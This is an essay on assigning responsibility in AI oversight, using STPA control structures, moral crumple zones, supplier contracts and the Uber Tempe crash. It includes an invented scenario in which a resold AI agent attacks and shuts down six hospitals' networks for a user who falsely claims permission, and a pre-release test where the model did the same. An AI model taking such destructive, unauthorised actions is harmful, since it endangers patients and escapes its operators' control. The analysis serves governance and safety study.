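Within nine months of the crash, Uber had put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that chime when the driver looks away, and found a way to keep Volvo's automatic braking switched on. It seems to have had the means to do much of this before the crash.

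The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate safety culture, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Only Vasquez faced a criminal charge, for negligent homicide. In March 2019 a county prosecutor had found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*), and the prosecutor's office gave no further explanation (Jones Day, 2019). In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (LAist, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*). Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone, but the prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only".

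The prosecutor draws the system boundary around the car and its operator. Vasquez had a duty and broke it, so she was not merely a scapegoat. But this boundary leaves out the managers who removed the second operator, so nobody would have to answer for that decision, which affected every car in the fleet.

### Duties that firms move by contract

Companies also draw boundaries through contracts that determine who has to do what. Cobbe, Veale and Singh make this point as part of a wider argument in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023). An AI product often depends on a chain of firms that supply data, models and computing to one another, and each firm can see only a few links of it. The paper calls this limit the "accountability horizon". Providers' terms of service also affect which legal duties fall on their customers, and small customers usually have to accept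 the terms as they are.

The problem is older than AI services. In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability for computer systems: many hands, software bugs, blaming the computer, and firms that own software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits all four and finds that machine learning raises new difficulties.

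Under the EU's AI Act, the original provider of an AI system can add one sentence to its terms ruling out changes that would make the system high-risk, and this can put the provider outside the boundary for such uses. Cape Fear Advisors' comparison of SpaceX's and Anthropic's filed terms mentions no duty to act if an AI model does harm.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes empirical documentation of the relationships between organisations in these chains as relatively underdeveloped, so it is hard to say how typical these examples are. An analyst therefore has to read the contracts for the particular system and compare them with the control structure. The manual in Matthias's account moved responsibility to the operator by giving the operator control, but a contract can move responsibility to an organisation without giving that organisation control.

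### The two tests applied to three actors

The first actor is an employee who approves the actions of a company's AI agents. Suppose the agents send 240 requests in an eight-hour day, or one every two minutes, and a proper check takes six minutes. The employee can check 80 and has to approve or refuse the other 160 unchecked. If the employee approves one of those and it deletes a customer's data, the records will show that a human approved it. The manager who decided how many agents one person should supervise made a choice much like Uber's when it removed the second operator.

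The second is a letting agency with five staff that uses a hosted AI agent to answer tenants. The agency's contract makes it responsible for testing the agent after each update to the underlying model, but it may not know when an update happens, and none of its staff know how to run such a test. The developer knows about the update and can test it, but has no duty to do so for this customer.

A cloud provider can cut off an AI model that is attacking other companies' computers, but it may have no duty to do so, and it seldom knows what its customers are running on its chips.

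| Actor | Constraint | What is missing | Result | A duty the actor could fulfil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approver | Stop harmful actions by agents | Time, and often information about consequences | Crumple zone | Check only irreversible actions, at a pace that management must keep manageable |
| Small deployer | Test the agent after each update | Information and skill | Crumple zone | Run a short test that the developer supplies, and stop using the agent if it fails |
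| Cloud provider outside the boundary | Cut off an AI model that is attacking others | A duty | Gap | Carry out a regulator's order within a fixed time |
| Cloud provider inside, with a duty to detect attacks | The same | Information about what the chips are doing | Crumple zone | Report evidence it already has, and act on orders |

The letting agency example shows how a crumple zone can hide a gap. No party that can test the update has the duty to do so, but the analyst may not notice because the agency is listed as the constraint's owner. The analyst therefore has to check both that every constraint has an owner and what that owner can do.

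The cloud provider example shows that bringing an actor inside the boundary can replace a gap with a crumple zone if the actor's new duty is too broad. The duties in the last column are narrower, and each leaves work for someone else. The approver's manager has to limit the number of requests, the developer has to write the test, and the regulator has to decide when to cut off an AI model. An oversight model that omits any of these people will again leave responsibility unassigned or misplaced.

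### A named person for every decision

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a named person own every consequential decision about a frontier AI system. Before anyone acts on the decision, a record should show who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Someone would later add the outcome. An independent supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary naming the decision's owner.

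A register would list each AI agent with a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running. They warn that the figure is rough because the survey was done for a company that sells control tools. Even if the true figure is half that, many agents have no owner, and the register would close that gap. It would also help the overloaded approver by making whoever wrote an agent's standing instructions responsible for them.

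The obvious risk is that organisations will use the named person as a scapegoat. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer with several conditions:

- The owner must be senior enough for the name to mean something, and the organisation must not be able to erase the trail by replacing them.
- The challenge must come before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the outcome.
- Anyone who says no needs protection, like workers on a Toyota production line, who can stop the factory without punishment.
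- Reviewers must judge the decision on what was known at the time, so that a reasonable decision with a bad result is defensible and an ignored warning is not.

These conditions handle authority and fairness well. They also base judgment on the decision rather than the result, for the sound reason that people who fear too much personal exposure choose whatever is easiest to defend. A surgeon, for example, can keep a low death rate by refusing to operate on the sickest patients.

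The proposal is weaker on time and information. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider both necessary for control, but their minimum standard for a public answer is a name, a date, a measurable number, and a stop that someone has used or tested (or an admission that nobody has). A company could meet that standard by naming the approver who gets 240 requests a day and publishing how many the approver refused. The standard would be stronger if the company also had to publish how many decisions each named person handles and how long a proper check takes.

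Executives senior enough to own a decision may not know enough about it. A release may follow hundreds of earlier decisions. If five executives split 300 decisions and spent two hours on each, every executive would need three full working weeks. That is feasible over several months of development, but only if most routine choices don't count as "consequential". Someone also has to own the decision about which choices count.

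There is no direct evidence yet that the scheme works. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on fifty older mechanisms, such as the jury and the flight recorder, and acknowledge that each analogy fails in some respect when applied to frontier AI. Three of the researchers disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The scheme's main strength is that a company can try it on its own at little cost. An analyst could then apply the two tests to the published names.

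### Explaining accidents without assigning blame

Leveson might object to using her theory to decide who is responsible at all. STAMP explains why accidents happen, and in *Engineering a Safer World* she calls blame "the enemy of safety". People who fear punishment hide their mistakes, which deprives controllers of feedback. An investigator who has found a culprit may also stop looking for other causes.

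A control structure can't establish guilt, because it doesn't show what a person knew or intended, and a broken constraint may have been impossible to meet. But every constraint is a duty, and assigning it to someone affects who will have to answer for a failure later, whatever the analyst intended. The NTSB, for example, investigates accidents to prevent others rather than to assign fault, yet news reports of Vasquez's sentencing cited its finding that she was the main cause.

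Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that if people can routinely escape blame for wrongdoing, they have less incentive to take care, and victims are less likely to be compensated. They also note the philosopher John Danaher's suggestion that responsibility gaps may strengthen the public's desire for a scapegoat.

A developer can keep the two purposes apart by protecting staff who report their own mistakes and leaving discipline to people who did not carry out the hazard analysis. For each constraint, the analyst should record who owns it, what that person needs in order to meet it, and who controls whether they get it. For the overloaded approver, the person in control would be the manager who sets the number of agents. That manager then needs a constraint too, even if adding one means moving the boundary.

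## One scenario under five boundaries, and how to test a choice

For the overloaded approver, extending the boundary to one manager is enough to include someone who can fix the problem. When many organisations contribute to a harm, it is harder to know how far to extend the boundary. An invented scenario shows what changes each time the boundary moves.

A Californian developer runs its AI model on computers it rents from a cloud provider. A reseller in another country, which uses the same provider, uses the model to build an agent that repairs computer networks. It sells the agent to 900 customers, but all their requests reach the developer through one account. One Friday night, a customer claims to work for a group of six hospitals in Ohio and tells the agent to "test" their network. The agent gets in through a flaw that the hospitals should have repaired five weeks earlier. It shuts down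 one hospital's systems every 90 minutes until all six are down, and two patients die because ambulances have to take them to more distant hospitals.

Investigators later learn three more things:

- Before release, the AI model had shut down a simulated hospital network for a tester who merely claimed to have permission. The managers who approved the release never saw the report.
- A regulator in the reseller's country had received a complaint that the reseller didn't check its customers, and told nobody abroad.
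- The first hospital complained to the cloud provider half an hour after its systems went down, but nobody there read the message until morning.

Suppose the US Congress owns the oversight model and wants to prevent deaths among patients. The table keeps the owner, the loss and the facts the same and changes only the boundary. Each row adds to the ones above it.

| Boundary | New hazard the analyst can state | New unsafe control action | Missing feedback | Who now appears responsible |
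|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | The AI model attacks networks for people who have no right to enter them | The developer leaves the reseller's account open during the attack | Which of the 900 customers sent a request | The developer's monitoring team |
| Plus compute suppliers | An attack continues from rented computers after a victim has reported it | The cloud provider suspends the reseller too late | Night-time complaints to someone who can act | The cloud provider |
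| Plus deployers and users | An agent works on a network without its owner's permission | The reseller gives a customer full access without checking the customer's claim | Confirmation from the hospitals | The reseller and the user |
| Plus foreign actors | A reseller that loses its American supplier serves the same customers with a foreign AI model | The foreign regulator closes the complaint without warning anyone abroad | A channel between the two countries' regulators | Both governments |
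| Plus the pre-release period and public defences | An AI model that can exploit a known flaw is on sale while hospitals still have the flaw | Managers approve the release without reading the failed test | Test results to those managers, and warnings to hospitals | The managers and the hospitals' IT department |

A court would probably start with the user under any of these boundaries, because the user attacked hospitals on purpose. The analysis focuses less on the user because a written duty not to attack hospitals would not have stopped this person.

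With the developer-only boundary, Congress learns that the developer should detect attacks sooner, which is sound advice but hard to follow when 900 customers look like one customer. Adding the reseller suggests a better requirement, that a network's owner confirm any job before the agent starts. Congress can't easily give orders to the reseller, but it can make American developers put this condition in their contracts and close the accounts of resellers that ignore it.

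Adding foreign actors helps Congress least, because Congress can set up only the U.S. half of a channel between regulators. The widest boundary leads to two remedies that take little effort: sending test reports to the people who approve releases and warning hospitals about the flaw. It also makes the hospitals' IT department look responsible. If the hospitals never gave that department enough staff to install repairs, it is a moral crumple zone, and the analyst should add whoever sets its budget to the model.

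### What a wide boundary costs

A model with *n* controllers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so five controllers have 10 and twelve have 66. Most pairs have no link, but the analyst still has to consider whether they need one. The missing channel between the two regulators, for example, is a finding about such a pair.

The number of checks also grows, because the analyst examines each control action for the four ways it could be unsafe. Ten control actions need 40 checks, and 60 need 240. At half an hour per check, the small analysis takes 20 hours and the large one takes 120. If the analyst gets one check in 20 wrong, the small analysis will contain two mistakes and the large one 12, and reviewers will have more trouble finding the 12.

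Leveson and Thomas recommend grouping hazards once a list has more than about seven to ten, because a long list is hard to review and makes gaps harder to spot. The hospital scenario has only five hazards because the table gives one for each boundary. A full analysis with the widest boundary could easily exceed that number.

### Nested models

An analyst can avoid much of this work by drawing several small models inside a simple large one. Leveson and Thomas do this with an aircraft's wheel brakes. Their first diagram shows the brakes as a single subsystem. They then "zoom in" to show the unit that controls the brakes, and zoom in again to show two controllers inside that unit.

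Suppose an analyst sorts twelve controllers into four groups of three. Each group contains three pairings, and the four groups form six pairings with each other, so the analyst has 18 pairings to consider instead of 66. In the hospital scenario, the outer model might show the developer, cloud provider, reseller and hospitals as four boxes. The control structure by Carlucci and colleagues could be a starting point for the model inside the developer's box.

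The other 48 pairings still exist, and some may matter. One might connect the provider's complaints desk with the developer's engineer on night duty. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysing parts separately works only if the parts behave the same alone as together and no feedback loops run between them, neither of which is true here.

Analysts therefore have to carry results between nested models. Congress might use the outer model to require that the provider suspend a customer within 30 minutes of confirming an attack. The analyst working on the provider's model may discover that night staff can't confirm an attack without the developer's logs. The outer model then needs a new link between the provider and the developer. If nobody carries such findings back, several small diagrams are worse than one wide one, because each looks complete.

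Nesting also lets different owners model their own parts of the system. The provider knows its night shifts far better than an analyst in Washington, and it can keep the details confidential as long as it reports what it needs from others.

### A procedure for testing a boundary

An analyst can test a boundary choice in five steps:

1. Name the model owner and the losses. Here they are Congress and the deaths of patients. If the developer owned the model, the reseller's regulator would be beyond its control, and the analyst would have to start again.
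2. Grade every actor on whether the owner can bind it, whether it can act, what feedback it gets and whether it can act in time. The cloud provider does well on the first two but badly on feedback. Actors that the owner can bind go inside for now.
3. Write an interface assumption for each actor left outside, with a date and a way to check it. For example: "As of December 2026, we assume that foreign regulators will not warn us about resellers. We will ask them again every six months."
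4. Move one actor across the line and repeat the analysis. Record which hazards and requirements appear or disappear, and whether someone else now looks responsible.
5. List the events that will reopen the choice, such as a new law, a merger or the release of an AI model's weights, and name the person who will watch for them.

The fourth step is the test. If the analyst moves the cloud provider outside the boundary, the requirement that someone read complaints at night disappears. With that requirement, the provider could have suspended the reseller soon after the first hospital complained, and the other five hospitals would have stayed open. Congress can impose the requirement, so the provider should stay inside. For this loss, the company that made the provider's chips can stay outside. Giving it four control actions adds 16 checks, but refusing to sell chips next year can't stop an attack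 already under way.

Sometimes moving an actor across the boundary changes who looks responsible without changing any requirement. The analyst should be suspicious of such a move, because it only shifts blame.

Moving one actor at a time across the boundary can miss actors that matter only together. For example, adding the foreign regulator achieves little if the reseller it supervises is outside the diagram. Testing every combination isn't realistic, since twelve actors allow 2¹², or 4,096, boundaries. A reasonable compromise is to test each actor alone, then each pair in which one controls or informs the other.

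#### Assumptions that stop being true

The third and fifth steps draw on a method that Leveson and Thomas describe for spotting rising risk. Engineers write down the assumptions behind a design, then watch for signs that they no longer hold. Leveson co-wrote a specification that records such assumptions for TCAS, the collision avoidance system that the aircraft over Überlingen carried. One is that airliners fly no faster than 600 knots, so two of them can approach each other at up to 1,200 knots. Another is that no more than 24 aircraft will be within five nautical miles. If either assumption stops holding, engineers have to revisit the calculations that depend on it.

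Leveson and Thomas use "signpost" for a foreseeable change that should trigger such a review. Other assumptions fail gradually and need regular checks. At Überlingen, safety depended on two air traffic controllers being in the control centre and on airlines training pilots to follow TCAS when it contradicted a controller. The centre had been breaking the first assumption at night for a while, and the airline involved had not met the second for a long time, apparently without anyone checking either.

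Even an accident may not lead people to correct an assumption. Leveson and Thomas describe a chemical company that judged a catalyst to be inert in the 1970s. The catalyst's composition and manufacture changed over the years, and two of the company's plants had explosions related to it. Engineers designing a new plant still assumed it was inert, and that plant later had a serious accident too. This is why the fifth step names a person to watch for the events as well as the events themselves. An oversight model of frontier AI could become outdated within months.

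### Who draws the line

The procedure starts with an owner and a list of losses, but somebody has to choose both. The systems theorist Werner Ulrich developed critical systems heuristics, a set of questions for challenging such choices. *Critical Systems Heuristics* (Ulrich and Reynolds, 2020) lists 12 questions in four groups, on motivation, control, knowledge and legitimacy. Each question is asked both about how things are and about how they ought to be.

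The table below applies one question from each group to the sale of the AI model in the hospital scenario, where the developer's executives make the decisions. The questions are meant to prompt debate, and the answers in the last column are open to argument.

| Group | Question | How things are | How they might be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Whose interests does the system serve? | Shareholders and customers | Patients' interests count too |
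| Control | What lies outside the decision-makers' control? | Whom the reseller accepts as customers | What independent testers conclude |
| Knowledge | Who counts as an expert? | The developer's engineers | Hospital staff as well |
| Legitimacy | Who speaks for people who are affected but not involved? | Nobody | A patients' organisation |

Ulrich's question about control is whether the developer *ought* to have the control it has, which the controllability rule doesn't address. A developer that hires its own testers has some control over them, so the rule would put them inside the developer's oversight model like any other staff. But if the developer can replace testers whose findings it dislikes, their feedback is worth less. The testers may still belong in the diagram, with a requirement that somebody else appoint them.

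Ulrich argues in *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)* that no method can find the right boundary. People can only make their boundary judgements visible, then leave the decision to a legitimate process, such as a democratic one. He also argues that experts and lay people "meet as equals" on these judgements. A patient who doesn't know how an AI model works can still properly object that the developer's list of losses doesn't include deaths.

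This equality has limits. Patients can say which losses should count, but they can't tell whether a cloud provider can detect an attack. The questions also provide no stopping point, because someone can always name another affected group. Ulrich himself considers them more useful when combined with other methods. The questions fit best in the first step of the procedure above, before the analyst has settled on an owner and losses.

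#### Mapping a welfare system with outsiders

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), a Dutch study, shows what outsiders can contribute to a control structure. It examined Avola, software that applies welfare law to help a city's caseworkers decide who may receive benefits. The city describes Avola in a public register of its algorithms. The researchers wanted to know how much of the surrounding system people could reconstruct from the register, and what they could add from experience.

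Eight people took part: four city staff, two people from the municipal ombudsman's office (which handles citizens' disputes with the city), and two from civil society organisations. Six joined three-hour mapping workshops, with city staff in one and outsiders in the other. They received a draft map and a worksheet with 11 questions, including "Where would you place yourself on the map?" and one about what was missing from it. Each person worked alone for 40 minutes before discussing the map with the group. The researchers combined the six maps into one and used it for STPA.

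Participants added different things depending on their jobs. City staff drew the politicians above the system, from the aldermen who commissioned Avola up to the national parliament. The civil society participants added ways to complain, including the data protection authority and the courts, and questioned who had carried out the risk assessments. The ombudsman's staff added the least, mainly counsellors and support organisations. They doubted that a map suited their work, and one said that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on it.

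The combined analysis revealed hazards that the register alone did not. The register stresses that a caseworker makes the final decision, but a civil society participant pointed out that the register can't show the conditions under which caseworkers decide. The researchers suggest that time pressure or having to justify any disagreement with Avola might discourage caseworkers from correcting it. Staff might also handle complaints one at a time and never notice that many people were reporting the same error. The city's internal assessment gave no error rate for Avola and called errors "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

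This evidence is encouraging but limited. The study was small, and neither welfare applicants nor Avola's developers took part. De Troya and colleagues compared their results with the register, not with a map that safety experts had drawn alone, so the study can't show how much the outsiders improved on ordinary STPA. Some findings came from the internal assessment, which the city let the researchers read.

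The method takes few enough resources to be worth trying on frontier AI. In the hospital scenario, someone from the provider's complaints desk could have told a workshop that nobody reads messages at night, and a nurse could have explained which systems patients can't do without for even an hour.

### How far analysts agree

Even trained analysts working from the same facts reach different results. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) describes an experiment in which safety practitioners analysed the Uber crash in Tempe. One of the three methods they used was CAST, the counterpart of STPA for past accidents. Thirty people completed the analysis twice, four weeks apart, and the researchers compared ten of them with one another.

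The study measured agreement as a correlation, where 1 means identical answers, 0 means no relationship and 0.8 counts as strong. For CAST, the median correlation between different analysts was 0.49, the highest of the three methods. The average correlation between people's answers and their own from four weeks earlier was similar, at 0.47, which suggests that much of the disagreement between analysts came from inconsistency rather than settled differences of opinion.

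The participants had an easy version of the task because they received a finished control structure and a list of 17 contributing factors, and only had to match and classify them. The researchers expected lower agreement if people had drawn their own control structures, and choosing a boundary would add another source of disagreement. But experienced analysts with more time might do better, since each analysis lasted only an hour and just two of the 30 participants rated their CAST expertise as medium or high beforehand.

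The evidence on STPA itself is similar. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) found that STPA identified more risks than two other methods. But participants' results showed only weak to moderate consistency when they repeated the analysis, and only weak to moderate agreement with an expert's. STPA did best of the four methods compared in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, by McCormack, Read and Hulme. But only one analyst used each method, so STPA's success could be due to its analyst.

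Model owners can deal with this by having two analysts draw the boundary separately and compare their reasons before either starts the full analysis. If only one includes the reseller, they can use the fourth step of the procedure to find out what depends on the difference. Agreement would be reassuring but not conclusive, because two people with the same training may both forget the hospital. At least one analyst should therefore come from outside the owner's organisation, and both should see what people like the nurse have added to the map.
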